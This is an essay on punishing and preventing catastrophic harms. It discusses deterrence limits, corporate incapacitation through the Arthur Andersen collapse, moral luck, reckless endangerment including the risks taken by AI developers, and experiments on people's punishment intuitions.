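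Suppose a company worth $4 billion can gain $1 billion by hiding a defect and has a 10% chance of being caught. Only a fine above $10 billion would deter it, but a court can take at most $4 billion. The company therefore expects to lose $400 million and gain $1 billion.

Coffee thought such cases were common because companies can hide many of their crimes. A person who falls ill from a toxic product may never learn what caused the illness. A safety violation can stay within one firm, which makes it harder to discover than price-fixing, which may involve dozens of companies and many employees. Prosecutors may also struggle to prove intent, because employees can tell themselves that a decision about safety was a matter of judgement. The potential gains are also large. Coffee imagined a $50,000 bribe that secures a $50 million defence contract.

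Most of this applies to the conduct that leads up to a disaster, because a company can conceal a failed safety test for years but would find it much harder to conceal an exploded plant. The best way out of the trap is therefore often to look harder for hidden conduct. If investigators raised the chance of detection from 10% to 30%, a fine of $3.4 billion would outweigh the $1 billion gain, and the company could pay it. This fits Beccaria's preference for certainty. Braithwaite (2022) likewise argues that governments should not simply maximise corporate punishment, because they also have to decide how much to spend on detection, warnings and persuading companies to repair harm.

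Better detection after a disaster would not make the $500 million precaution worthwhile for the company, because the calculation already assumed that the company would be caught. Inspectors would have to notice the missing precaution before the disaster.

Coffee also described a problem he called "overspill", in which a fine large enough to matter to a company falls partly on people who had no part in the crime, such as shareholders. Judges may be reluctant to impose such a fine. He proposed taking the fine in newly issued shares, and he wanted prosecutors to pursue managers as well as companies. Four decades later, in *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) still thought corporate criminal liability could deter misconduct, but judged that it largely failed in practice, partly because prosecutors made lenient agreements with companies.

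### When the smaller wrong already draws the maximum

A penalty that deters some people from a crime can encourage those who commit it anyway to do something worse. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a state that executes people for minor assault as well as for murder. Someone who has decided on the assault risks no further punishment by killing his victim. If a thief will lose his hand for stealing $5, he may as well steal $5,000. Stigler called the extra discouragement from a heavier penalty *marginal deterrence*, and Bentham described the same idea when he said that offenders should have a reason to refrain from every additional part of the harm.

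Marginal deterrence, the threat of a heavier penalty for a further crime, disappears once an offender already faces the maximum penalty. Breivik already faced it before he arrived on Utøya, so ordinary sentencing gave him no reason to spare anyone there.

A company can be in the same position without intending any harm. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is choosing between two designs for a plant, and each has a 1% chance of failing. A failure would do $10 billion of damage with the more expensive design and $100 billion with the cheaper one. Either accident would bankrupt the company, so liability gives it no reason to pay more for the safer design.

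Legislators can restore some marginal deterrence by punishing smaller wrongs less. If courts took only $5 billion for the $10 billion accident, the company would have another $5 billion to lose in the larger one, and it would be willing to pay up to $50 million more for the safer design. But the safer design reduces expected harm by $900 million, so this incentive is still much too weak. Saving part of the penalty for the larger accident would also leave victims of the smaller one without half their compensation and give companies less reason to prevent accidents of that size.

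Stigler pointed out that the expected penalty can rise with the seriousness of a crime even when the sentence does not, because the police search harder for a murderer than for a shoplifter. This works for crimes that people can hide, but it does not help much with the two designs, because everybody would know whose plant it was after either accident.

### Using people as means and punishing the innocent

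The deterrence theorist also has to answer Kant's objection to punishing a person merely as a means. If a judge adds ten years to a prisoner's sentence to deter others, the prisoner loses those years because other people are tempted to commit crimes.

The usual reply is that the state announced the penalty in advance and the prisoner could have avoided it by obeying the law. H. L. A. Hart thought it important that people can foresee what the law will do to them and plan their lives around it. This is a good reason to punish only people who had a fair chance to obey, but it does not show how severe the punishment may be, since drivers could also avoid a death penalty for illegal parking by parking legally.

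Deterrence might justify punishing someone who has done nothing. In 1957 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who could prevent deadly race riots by framing an innocent man for a rape. If the public believed the man was guilty, convicting him would work as well as convicting the actual rapist.

Defenders of deterrence answer that a policy of punishing innocent people would fail in practice. Stigler noted that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, because it leaves people with less to gain by obeying the law. If a guilty person has a 50% chance of conviction and an innocent one has a 10% chance, committing the crime adds only 40 percentage points to the risk. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), John Rawls imagined an institution, which he called "telishment", that let officials frame people whenever this served the public. He thought it would be hard to justify, because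 officials could abuse it and nobody would know whether a convict was guilty or who might be framed next.

These answers are persuasive about ordinary crime, but they depend on the size of the benefit. A few wrongful convictions would not be worth a small reduction in burglary, but on a strict count of consequences they might well be worth a lower chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. This objection to deterrence is therefore stronger when the possible harm is enormous.

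When threats against an offender himself are not enough to deter him, innocent people become more useful as targets. A man who is willing to die for his cause may still love his children, so a state could threaten him with more than his own death by threatening theirs. Imperial Chinese law extended the punishment for treason to a traitor's relatives. The maximum penalty is as low as it is partly because decent states refuse to punish people for what their relatives did.

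### Desert as an upper limit

Many philosophers accept that the purpose of punishment is to prevent crime but do not want this purpose to decide every case. Rawls separated the legislator's job of considering whether a system of punishment will do good in future from the judge's job of deciding whether the defendant broke the law. A judge who framed someone for the public good would be abandoning the system that the legislator had reason to set up.

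Rawls treats the ban on punishing the innocent as part of a system that can be defended by its results. Hart made the ban less dependent on results, because he thought it unfair to punish someone who had not broken the law even when doing so would reduce crime.

Others applied the restriction to how severely a court may punish as well as whom. In *The Future of Imprisonment* (1974), the criminologist Norval Morris argued that what an offender deserves should limit his sentence without fixing it exactly. On this kind of mixed theory, a court may punish an offender less than he deserves if a lighter sentence is enough, but not more, even to deter others.

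A court that follows this theory has to impose the smallest of the penalty needed for deterrence, the most the offender deserves, and the penalty ceiling. Suppose someone steals a $50 shirt and shops catch only one thief in a hundred. Deterrence would require a fine of about $5,000. If the court thinks the thief deserves a fine of at most $500, it can impose no more than that and has to accept that some people will keep stealing shirts.

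When the harm is enormous, what the offender deserves may no longer limit the penalty. If what he deserves rises with the harm he causes, someone responsible for 10,000 deaths deserves more than any court can impose. The court then compares only the penalty needed for deterrence and the highest penalty possible. For the company that skipped the $500 million precaution, deterrence would require about $56 billion and the ceiling is $10 billion, so the court takes everything the company has. The penalty for a person could be milder. If the threat of ten years in prison were enough to make plant managers careful, Bentham would object to a longer sentence.

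But Bentham's objection also weakens as the harm grows. Suppose that raising a manager's sentence from ten years to thirty would lower the chance of another $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.99%. That would reduce expected harm by $10 million, which could easily outweigh the burden of twenty more years on one prisoner. Almost any increase in severity would be worthwhile if it had some deterrent effect, and desert would no longer limit the sentence.

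Suppose a technician at a chemical plant skips a routine check because he wants to go home. On most evenings this would do no harm, but this time a leak kills 10,000 people. If what he deserves depends on the number of deaths, a life sentence is no more than he deserves, and a court may impose it to deter other technicians. A mixed theorist who finds this unjust has to explain why he deserves less than the harm would suggest, perhaps because he was only careless and had no idea anyone would die.

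## The case for incapacitation

If a court wanted only to incapacitate the technician who skipped his check, it would ask whether he was likely to cause another leak. If he was, it could ban him from working in chemical plants. The same ban would do whether the leak had killed one person or 10,000, because it only has to keep him away from the equipment. Similarly, an ordinary prison can hold a man who killed a million people. Incapacitation needs only enough restraint to prevent a repetition, so it does not have to match the harm or outweigh the offender's gain.

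The offender's wealth also matters less. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for a $100 billion disaster, but inspectors can close its plant even if it cannot pay. But a court cannot incapacitate an offender until he has offended, so incapacitation does not protect his first victims, and it is no use if the first disaster kills everyone.

### Restraining people and companies

Short of killing a dangerous person, the surest way to incapacitate him is to detain him for as long as the danger lasts, as Norwegian courts can do with Breivik. Banning an offender from a profession is cheaper and leaves him free to do other work, but the ban has to cover the jobs in which he could do harm.

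In 2001 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a fraud case against the accounting firm Arthur Andersen over its audits of Waste Management. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) reports that the SEC suspended four Andersen partners from practising before it as accountants. By the time the SEC announced the sanctions, Andersen had promoted one of the four to managing partner of global risk management, where his duties included limiting the firm's exposure to lawsuits. He also devised the policy on keeping and destroying clients' records that became central to Andersen's prosecution a year later. A ban on audit work would not obviously have stopped him from devising that policy.

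In *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations*, Thomas (2019) argues that companies can be incapacitated even though they cannot go to prison. Lawyers have often concluded the opposite. Thomas argues that some penalties companies already face make more sense as attempts to incapacitate them than as attempts to deter or reform them.

An agency can withdraw a company's licence, which stops only the licensed activity. A government can also refuse the company public contracts, but this incapacitates it only if the government was buying the dangerous product. Otherwise it works more like a fine. In 1993, after a scandal at the property company Colonial Realty, Andersen agreed to stay out of one kind of real estate work in Connecticut for two years and to forgo state contracts for one. It could still audit companies elsewhere. The SEC later found that between 1992 and 1997 Andersen had knowingly or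 recklessly issued misleading reports on Waste Management.

The heaviest sanction is forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". American companies get their charters from individual states. In *Federal Corporate Charter Revocation*, Noonan (2012) proposes that Congress let federal courts revoke the charters of companies repeatedly convicted of certain crimes. He defends the idea mainly as deterrence and retribution. Revocation is an odd way to incapacitate a company, because it abolishes the legal entity but leaves its factories standing.

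Thomas prefers clear prohibitions to the internal reforms that prosecutors often demand from companies, which he considers complicated and doubts are useful. Diamantis, in *Corporate Incapacitation* (2019), replies that incapacitation destroys something of social value while reform tries to build something, so incapacitation should only serve the other aims of punishment. His objection is stronger against dissolution than against a narrow ban, since a chemical company banned from making one poison can still make paint. For very dangerous activities, prohibition also has a practical advantage over reform, because an inspector can see whether a reactor is running much more easily than she can judge whether its managers have become more careful.

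### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and its clients included Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting scandal. On 23 October 2001, a few days after Andersen learned of an SEC inquiry into Enron, its Houston staff began shredding Enron documents. They were told to stop on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. Prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice on 14 March 2002, and a jury convicted it on 15 June. By the time Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August, its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

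In October, the judge fined the firm $500,000, which it could easily have paid a year earlier. The conviction had a much heavier consequence under SEC rules, which barred a firm with a felony conviction from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver. As Brickey explains, the SEC had given no assurance that it would.

Many clients left Andersen before the verdict. Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues (2008), in *Competition for Andersen's Clients*, found that fewer than 20 public companies left in January and February 2002. Between 20 and 40 left each week in March, the month of the indictment, and 80 left in the week after the trial began. By 1 July only 100 remained. Kohlbeck and colleagues warn against reading too much into these dates, because a company can hardly change auditors during an annual audit. Andersen also faced enormous lawsuits from Enron's investors. The conviction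 made its exit from auditing certain, but the firm might have failed without it.

On 31 May 2005, the US Supreme Court overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the Court held that the law applied only to people conscious of doing wrong, and that prosecutors had to connect the shredding to a particular official proceeding. The trial judge had not made this clear to the jury. The Court called it "striking how little culpability the instructions required" (quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). The ruling did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and by then little of the firm remained to benefit from it.

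A Cato Institute article objects that Andersen received a corporate death sentence before exhausting its appeals. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* applies the usual arguments about executing people to Andersen's case and concludes that the penalty was justified. Brickey also defends the prosecution, pointing out that a $7 million fine, a formal censure and a court order in the Waste Management case had done little to change the firm. Even so, the reversal of Andersen's conviction shows a difficulty with incapacitating a business that depends on trust, because a court can restore an auditor's licence after a six-month suspension but cannot make its clients return.

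After Andersen's collapse, many lawyers came to believe that a conviction, or even an indictment, could kill a large company. Prosecutors often used deferred prosecution agreements instead, under which they hold off on criminal charges while a company carries out reforms. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, checked what had happened to publicly traded companies convicted in the United States between 2001 and 2010, and found that none had failed because of its conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from a draft of his article:

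| What happened to the company | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in business, on the same stock exchange and under the same name | 36 |
| Merged with or sold to another company on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed for reasons other than the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |
| Total | 51 |

Andersen was not in the sample because it was a partnership with no traded shares. The 51 companies were also not selected at random. If prosecutors offered agreements to the companies that a conviction was most likely to destroy, the companies they did convict would be unusually likely to survive. Markoff accepts that some companies are fragile, and would keep deferred prosecution for cases in which a conviction threatens a company's core business. A conviction that bars an auditor from auditing is one of the clearest examples.

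Markoff wanted to show that prosecutors could safely convict more companies. But his result also means that a conviction by itself does very little to incapacitate a company. A court or agency that wants to stop a company from doing something has to prohibit that activity.

### Predicting who is dangerous

A prisoner kept in detention because he might kill again is losing his freedom over something he has not done. One reply is that he gave up some of his claim to freedom by committing the first crime, which would also explain why the state may not lock up an equally dangerous neighbour with a clean record. It is harder to explain why he should lose that claim forever for one crime, especially if he has already served the sentence he deserved. The objection has less force against restraints on companies, because a company does not suffer when it loses a licence, though its employees may.

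Predictions are also often wrong. Suppose 1,000 men are due for release after serving sentences for murder, and 50 of them would kill again. An assessment correctly identifies 80% of the dangerous men and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. It will flag 40 dangerous men and 190 harmless ones. If the parole board keeps all of them in prison, more than four out of five of the men it holds would not have killed again. The board may never discover these mistakes, because a man in prison cannot show that he would have been safe outside. But if it releases one of the ten dangerous men the assessment missed, the mistake will become public when he kills again.

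The case for incapacitation grows stronger with the size of the harm. Detaining 190 harmless men to stop 40 murderers is a hard choice, but if each of the 40 would have killed a million people, almost anyone would make it. If only expected deaths count, a 1-in-10,000 chance that a man will kill a million people is as bad as the certainty that he will kill 100. That would justify holding him for life even though he is almost certainly harmless. Incapacitation does not need a penalty that matches an enormous harm, but it can require restraining people on very weak evidence. The evidence is also likely to be weak, because catastrophes are rare and forecasters have few past cases to test their predictions against.

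Companies can change faster than people. Alexander and Arlen, in *Does Conviction Matter?*, argue that after a crime, companies often replace managers, reform their governance or hire an outside monitor, and may then be less likely to offend than before. An agency that dissolves a company for what its former managers did may be acting after the danger has passed.

### When rivals take over the work

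Locking up a burglar makes his victims' neighbours safer, but locking up a drug dealer may achieve less, because another dealer can take over his corner. Andersen's case was closer to the dealer's, since its clients still needed audits and its staff still needed jobs.

Kohlbeck and colleagues identified 65 Andersen offices in the United States that served public companies. The four remaining large firms bought 39 of them and kept 70% of those offices' clients. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting* that buyers paid an average of more than $100,000 for each partner, who typically brought a list of clients. The trade magazine CFO reported that about 750 partners and 7,000 other employees had joined the four firms, and quoted a recruiter saying that even people who had worked on the Enron account were finding jobs easily. In 2014 a tax firm took over the Andersen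 name, and its company history mentions the many partners who had come from the old firm or its large rivals.

Whether this made the public safer depends on what had been dangerous about Andersen. Brickey blames a "culture of noncompliance", and the move to other firms may have broken up that culture. Some former Andersen partners were annoyed that their new colleagues double-checked their work. But if the danger came from auditors being too close to their clients, buying a whole office and its client list would have preserved it.

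Dissolving a company that develops a dangerous technology may not reduce the risk of disaster if its rivals take over its work. Suppose five rival companies are developing the technology, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If a court dissolved one company and its work ended, the risk would fall to about 7.8%. But suppose the other four hire its engineers, buy its equipment and license its designs, and each does a quarter more work than before. If risk rises in proportion to work, each now has a 2.5% chance of causing a disaster, and the total risk is still about 9.6%.

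Dissolving a company does more good if it was unusually careless. Suppose it had a 6% chance of causing a disaster and its four rivals had a 1% chance each, so the chance of at least one disaster was 9.7%. If the rivals take over its work and do it as carefully as their own, that chance falls to 4.9%. If the company's engineers move to the rivals and bring their careless habits, the chance barely changes. A court therefore needs to know whether the danger comes from the company's management, its staff or the technology itself.

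One remedy is to act on the dangerous capacity instead of its owner. A court that closes a laboratory could order its virus stocks destroyed, forbid anyone to buy its equipment without a new licence, and ban the managers responsible from working for a competitor. Legal burdens that follow the assets can also discourage buyers. PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the four surviving firms, bought no Andersen offices, partly because it feared acquiring Andersen's legal problems. Powers to shut down AI systems also act on the capacity, unlike proposals to dissolve the companies that build superintelligent AI. Designs are the hardest to contain, because engineers can take their knowledge of how a machine works anywhere.

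The other remedy is to restrict the whole industry. If all five companies have to stop, nobody in the country that imposes the ban can take over the work, but foreign companies still could. The ban also burdens the four companies that have done nothing wrong.

### From punishment to regulation

A state that bans all five companies from an activity is regulating the four innocent ones, not punishing them. The same would be true if it banned a newly discovered poison. The ban is still regulation even though the companies may lose more money than they would from a criminal fine.

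The difference is less obvious when the state restrains only one person or company. A useful test is whether the state would do the same to someone equally dangerous who had broken no law. A driver who loses his licence because his eyesight has failed has not been punished. Someone who loses his for a year for driving drunk may have lost it partly because he deserved to. The SEC's rule on convicted auditors fell between these two cases. A conviction triggered the ban, but the SEC could waive it, so the agency could have treated Andersen's crime simply as evidence about whether investors could trust the firm's audits.

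The test matters because the state owes people different things when it punishes them and when it regulates them. Before it punishes someone, it must prove his guilt, and on most views it may not punish him more than he deserves. Regulation isn't limited by what a person deserves, but it doesn't entitle the state to make anyone suffer. A man who remains in detention after serving the sentence he deserved is much like a patient in quarantine, and the state should make his life as normal as safety allows. It might also owe him compensation, which would sound absurd if he were still being punished.

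A regulator can refuse a licence before any crime has occurred, so a company's clean record would not entitle it to one. The company could fairly ask to see the evidence of danger.

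## Whether desert depends on the harm done or the risk knowingly taken

A court that wants to punish someone rather than just restrain him has to know what he deserves. Consider again the technician who skipped a safety check, and a leak then killed 10,000 people. If desert depends on the harm, he deserves far more punishment than Breivik, and more than any court could impose. If it depends on culpability, he may deserve less than someone who plans and commits a single murder. A few years in prison might then be all he deserves, in which case the penalty ceiling would make no difference to him.

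Most people whose work could cause a disaster are more like the technician than like Breivik. Some are careless and never think about the danger. Others are reckless, meaning they knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk of harm.

### Two drunk drivers

Suppose two people leave the same pub equally drunk and drive home at the same speed, and both cars mount the pavement at a bend. One pavement is empty, but on the other the car kills a child who is waiting to cross. The two cases differ only in where a child was standing. In England, the driver who killed her could go to prison for life, while the other driver, if a court convicts him only of drink-driving, faces at most six months.

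The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed this problem, which Williams called *moral luck*, in papers from 1976. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that no bystander does, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. So how a person should feel seems to depend partly on what he causes, but the lorry driver deserves no punishment, since he did nothing wrong.

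Nagel thought most people hold two conflicting beliefs. They believe that we can blame people only for what they control, but also that a drunk driver who kills someone is to blame for more than one who doesn't, though both have done something wrong. Nagel saw that luck affects much more than results. A German who moved to Argentina on business in 1930 and lived there quietly might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed at home. If we ignore everything that depends on luck, there may be little left to blame anyone for, and Nagel did not claim to have a solution.

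### Punishing the choice alone

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that an offender deserves punishment for choosing to impose a risk on other people without a good enough reason, whether or not harm results. How much he deserves depends on how great he believed the risk was and why he took it. On their view, the two drunk drivers deserve the same punishment because they made the same choice. A murderer is on the same scale but much higher, because he thinks his victim will very probably die and has a terrible reason for acting.

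Alexander and Ferzan would not punish negligence, because they think only the offender's own beliefs count. If the technician never thought about a leak, he would go unpunished, though his employer could dismiss him and the victims' families could sue. Many people find this hard to accept. The theory also seems to reward a manager who avoids reading safety reports. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that a manager who suspects a danger and refuses to look is already choosing to run a risk. But a manager who has never doubted that his plant is safe would be innocent on their theory, even if the plant killed many people.

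Punishment based on culpability can still be severe. Suppose a drunk driver thinks he has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one person, while the director of a laboratory thinks her experiment has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million. The driver accepts an expected harm of 0.001 deaths, and the director accepts an expected harm of 1,000 deaths. If culpability rises with the expected harm a person knowingly accepts, the director may deserve the maximum penalty as soon as she starts the experiment, even if nothing goes wrong. She may still deserve less than a man who murders 1,000 people, because he wanted his victims dead and she hoped to cure a disease.

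### Why results might count

Michael Moore, a leading retributivist, defends the ordinary view in *Placing Blame* (1997) that a reckless person can deserve punishment without harming anybody, but deserves more if he does cause harm. Part of his evidence is that a driver who narrowly misses a child is mostly relieved, while a driver who kills her may feel guilty for the rest of his life. Moore treats such guilt as a sign of what the driver deserves.

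Moore also argues that the objection from luck would rule out blame for choices as well as results. We ordinarily say that a rifleman who aims and hits his target controlled the result, although a gust of wind could have spoiled the shot. If we demand more control than that, we cannot blame him for his choice either, because he didn't control the upbringing and temptations that led to it. On Moore's view, we must either accept some luck in what people deserve or conclude that nobody deserves anything.

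David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, weakens this argument by distinguishing luck in what people choose from luck in what results. If two people are equally ready to steal and only one is tempted, they end up different, because that one becomes a thief. But a gunman whose shot misses is the same person, and has acted in the same way, as he would have if it had hit. We can therefore accept that luck affects people's choices and still deny that luck in the results changes what they deserve.

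Even if Moore is right that results matter, what someone deserves need not rise in proportion to the number of victims. Someone who agrees with Moore could think that the technician deserves five years instead of one because 10,000 people died. To conclude that the technician deserves more than any possible penalty, we would have to assume that each further death adds a good deal to what he deserves, even though he made only one mistake.

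### Punishment as a lottery

Lewis asked why courts punish murder more severely than an equally determined attempt that fails. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, but only Dee hits. They are equally wicked and dangerous. The law cannot deter success separately from attempts, because someone who attempts murder makes no further choice about whether to succeed. Success is some evidence that an attacker tried harder, but Lewis thinks it is very poor evidence. Even if older attackers tended to be more determined than younger ones, we wouldn't think it fair to lengthen their sentences because of their age.

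The best defence Lewis could find for the practice is that courts are running a lottery without realising it. He begins with an open lottery, in which a man who gave his victim an 80% chance of dying draws one of ten straws and is executed if he gets one of the eight short ones. Lewis then changes the procedure one step at a time. Officials could draw the straws before the trial. They could give the winners a short prison term, so that people still took the trial seriously. They could replace the straws with a re-enactment of the crime, and execute the attacker if the stand-in for his victim died.

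Finally, officials could skip the re-enactment and let the outcome of the original crime decide the penalty. The attacker then gets the heavy penalty if his victim dies and the light one if his victim lives, which is what courts already do. On this account, Dee and Dum receive the same sentence, a risk of death equal to the risk they imposed, and Dee happens to lose the lottery. Lewis could find no step at which a just procedure became unjust. He still doubted that the lottery was just, and wrote, "Most likely it isn't, but I don't understand why not."

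The lottery works less well for very large harms. An offender who imposes a 1% risk of death on one person faces a 1% risk of death himself. If each additional victim adds to his own risk, he faces certain death once he has imposed a 1% risk on 100 people, and the court cannot increase the penalty if he endangers a million more. The laboratory director could receive only the lottery's light penalty, because if her experiment killed everyone, no court would be left to impose the heavy one.

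### Risking other people's lives for a benefit

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with his two closest relatives as a bridge begins to lift for a passing ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström would refuse. A hundred such jumps, with four people in each car, would on average kill four people and save a combined total of about 33 hours, or about one death for every eight hours saved.

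Now suppose the driver doesn't ask, and the car lands safely. His passengers are shaken but unhurt. If desert depended only on harm, he would deserve no punishment. Most people would probably still be furious with him, which suggests that taking the risk was a large part of what he did wrong.

Häggström compares the taxi driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5. He notes that nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance of catastrophe, that far more was at stake, and that Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or none of the people at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences require more restraint from Altman than from the driver. But it's much harder to prove that someone knowingly took a serious risk when nobody can say how large it was, and the possible benefits were also far larger than five minutes saved. OpenAI released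 GPT-5 in August 2025 and no catastrophe followed. That answers the charge against Altman if desert depends on the harm done, but if it depends on the risk knowingly taken, the lack of a catastrophe no more excuses him than arriving safely would excuse the taxi driver.

Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustified, so the possible benefit matters. Patients accept operations with a 1% chance of death if the disease is more dangerous. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly said he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development, because advanced AI might save us from other threats. Aaronson called the highest such chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter".

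Häggström replies that risks add up if developers apply such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of surviving 35 releases. He also calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But he does not treat this figure as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. The same disagreement affects desert, because a theory that measures culpability by expected deaths could imply that an engineer who believes their work has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is more culpable than a serial killer.

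A passenger who agrees to the jump has less to complain about if it fails. But eight billion people cannot each have a veto, because one refusal would then stop any large project, including most dams and airports. Häggström accepts this, and says AI companies should instead get democratic consent from well-informed voters. A vote would not justify every risk it approved, since a majority can impose a danger on a minority who gain nothing from it. Still, an honest company that follows the voters' decision is less culpable than one that hides its safety tests from them.

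### Reckless endangerment

Many legal systems already punish people who endanger others without injuring them. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have used as a template, makes reckless endangerment an offence. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant's conduct placed, or may have placed, someone in danger of death or serious injury, and that he consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A man who fires a gun towards a row of houses can be guilty even if he hits nobody.

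Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly endangering another person carries a maximum of a year in prison. Recklessly risking a catastrophe by fire, explosives, poison gas or similar means is a separate offence with the same maximum, even if it endangers a million people. Someone who recklessly causes a catastrophe can get five years, and each death can bring a manslaughter charge with a maximum of ten. The drafters evidently agreed with Moore that results matter. Pennsylvania allows up to seven years for risking a catastrophe.

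A risk can be substantial without being likely. If a man loaded one live round into a gun with 100 chambers and fired it at a stranger for fun, no court would excuse him because the stranger had a 99% chance of surviving. Everybody knows what bullets do, but when nobody has yet seen a danger, prosecutors have to argue by comparison, and courts may not accept the comparison. A judge who has convicted drivers for reckless car chases would have little trouble convicting someone for a reckless boat chase, but she might find it harder to see new software as the equivalent of a bridge built from weak steel.

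Disagreement among experts makes a conviction harder still. If some put the chance of disaster at one in ten and others at one in a million, the prosecutor will struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial, and may struggle even more to prove that the defendant knew it was. The best evidence would often be the company's own estimate of the danger, so prosecutions could discourage companies from making honest estimates. If every company in an industry runs the same risk, defence lawyers can also argue that their client did nothing unusual.

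Courts have good reasons to be cautious. People should be able to tell in advance what counts as a crime, and if an alarming theory were enough to convict, prosecutors could charge almost anyone who built something new. But when a disaster can happen only once, a court that waits for similar accidents will never act in time.

Courts may also require the danger to be real. In Pennsylvania, pointing an unloaded gun at someone is not reckless endangerment, however frightened the victim is. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on earth. Three of them studied the question and judged it very unlikely, though they wrote that more work on it was "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so by Pennsylvania's standard the test did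 not put the whole world in danger. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, what the people in charge deserve depends on how likely they thought ignition was, and whether testing a weapon in wartime was a good enough reason to run that risk.

### What people in fact punish

Moore's argument depends partly on feelings he expects most people to share, and psychologists have tested some of them. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, asked 336 Princeton students to recommend punishments for deliberate crimes. In some versions they varied the crime's seriousness, describing either embezzlement or the dumping of toxic waste. In others they varied the motive, so that an embezzler either helped underpaid factory workers or paid off gambling debts. They also varied how easy the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get, which should matter to anyone trying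 to deter crime.

The average recommended severity rose from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale when the offender deserved more, or roughly from several months in jail to just over a year. Detection and publicity made no significant difference. In a further study with 351 participants, people said they strongly favoured deterrence but still set sentences according to desert. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), by the same researchers, reports two earlier experiments in which sentences rose with the seriousness of the crime but not with the chance that the offender would do it again.

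Later work mostly agrees. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* reports nine preregistered studies, with an overall small-to-medium effect favouring retributive motives. One of the nine repeated the design of Carlsmith and colleagues with everyday misbehaviour and got a similar result, while another found no preference for retribution among children about nine years old. These experiments show that people care more about desert than deterrence. They are much weaker evidence on whether desert depends on harm or culpability, because a company that dumps toxic waste to save money does more harm than an embezzler and may also seem more wicked.

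In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (1999), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested Becker's idea that penalties should rise as detection becomes less likely. They asked 699 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, to set punitive damages in three injury cases. Each victim had already received $200,000 in compensation from a company with annual profits of about $150 million. The researchers told participants how often companies had to pay in such cases.

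| How often companies have to pay | Average punitive award | Award needed to make up for the cases that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | $893,769 | $19.8 million |
| 1 case in 10 | $973,268 | $1.8 million |
| 1 case in 5 | $1,012,069 | $800,000 |

The difference between the average awards was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what deterrence would require. The averages were calculated on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of a few enormous awards. Exxon, which was then fighting punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez spill, helped pay for this experiment.

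The researchers then questioned 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year students learn the economic theory of deterrence. Of these, 75% rejected a plan to impose higher tax penalties in Utah than in California because Utah had fewer tax agents. 84% disagreed with a judge who cancelled punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue. Some students may have objected mainly to treating people in two states differently, but that would not explain their answers about the employer.

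*Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) reports earlier experiments in which people largely agreed about how outrageous a company's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but disagreed widely about the dollar amount. Greater harm to the victim led to much larger awards. According to Schkade and colleagues, harm makes people want more punishment without making them more outraged by the conduct. This is close to how the law treats the two drunk drivers. We may condemn their behaviour equally and still want a longer sentence for the one who killed.

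People seem to respond less reliably to the number of victims. Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell asked 60 participants to read about a fraud with either three victims or 30. Those who read about 30 judged the crime less severe and recommended less punishment, according to Cognition and Culture's *The scope-severity paradox*. Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010) attributes this to people responding more emotionally to individual victims than to a crowd. Nordgren and McDonnell saw the same pattern in real jury verdicts. But the science writer Ben Goldacre, whose column is the subject of the TUC's *multiple killers face lower penalties*, cautioned that companies that harm many people may also be larger and have better lawyers.

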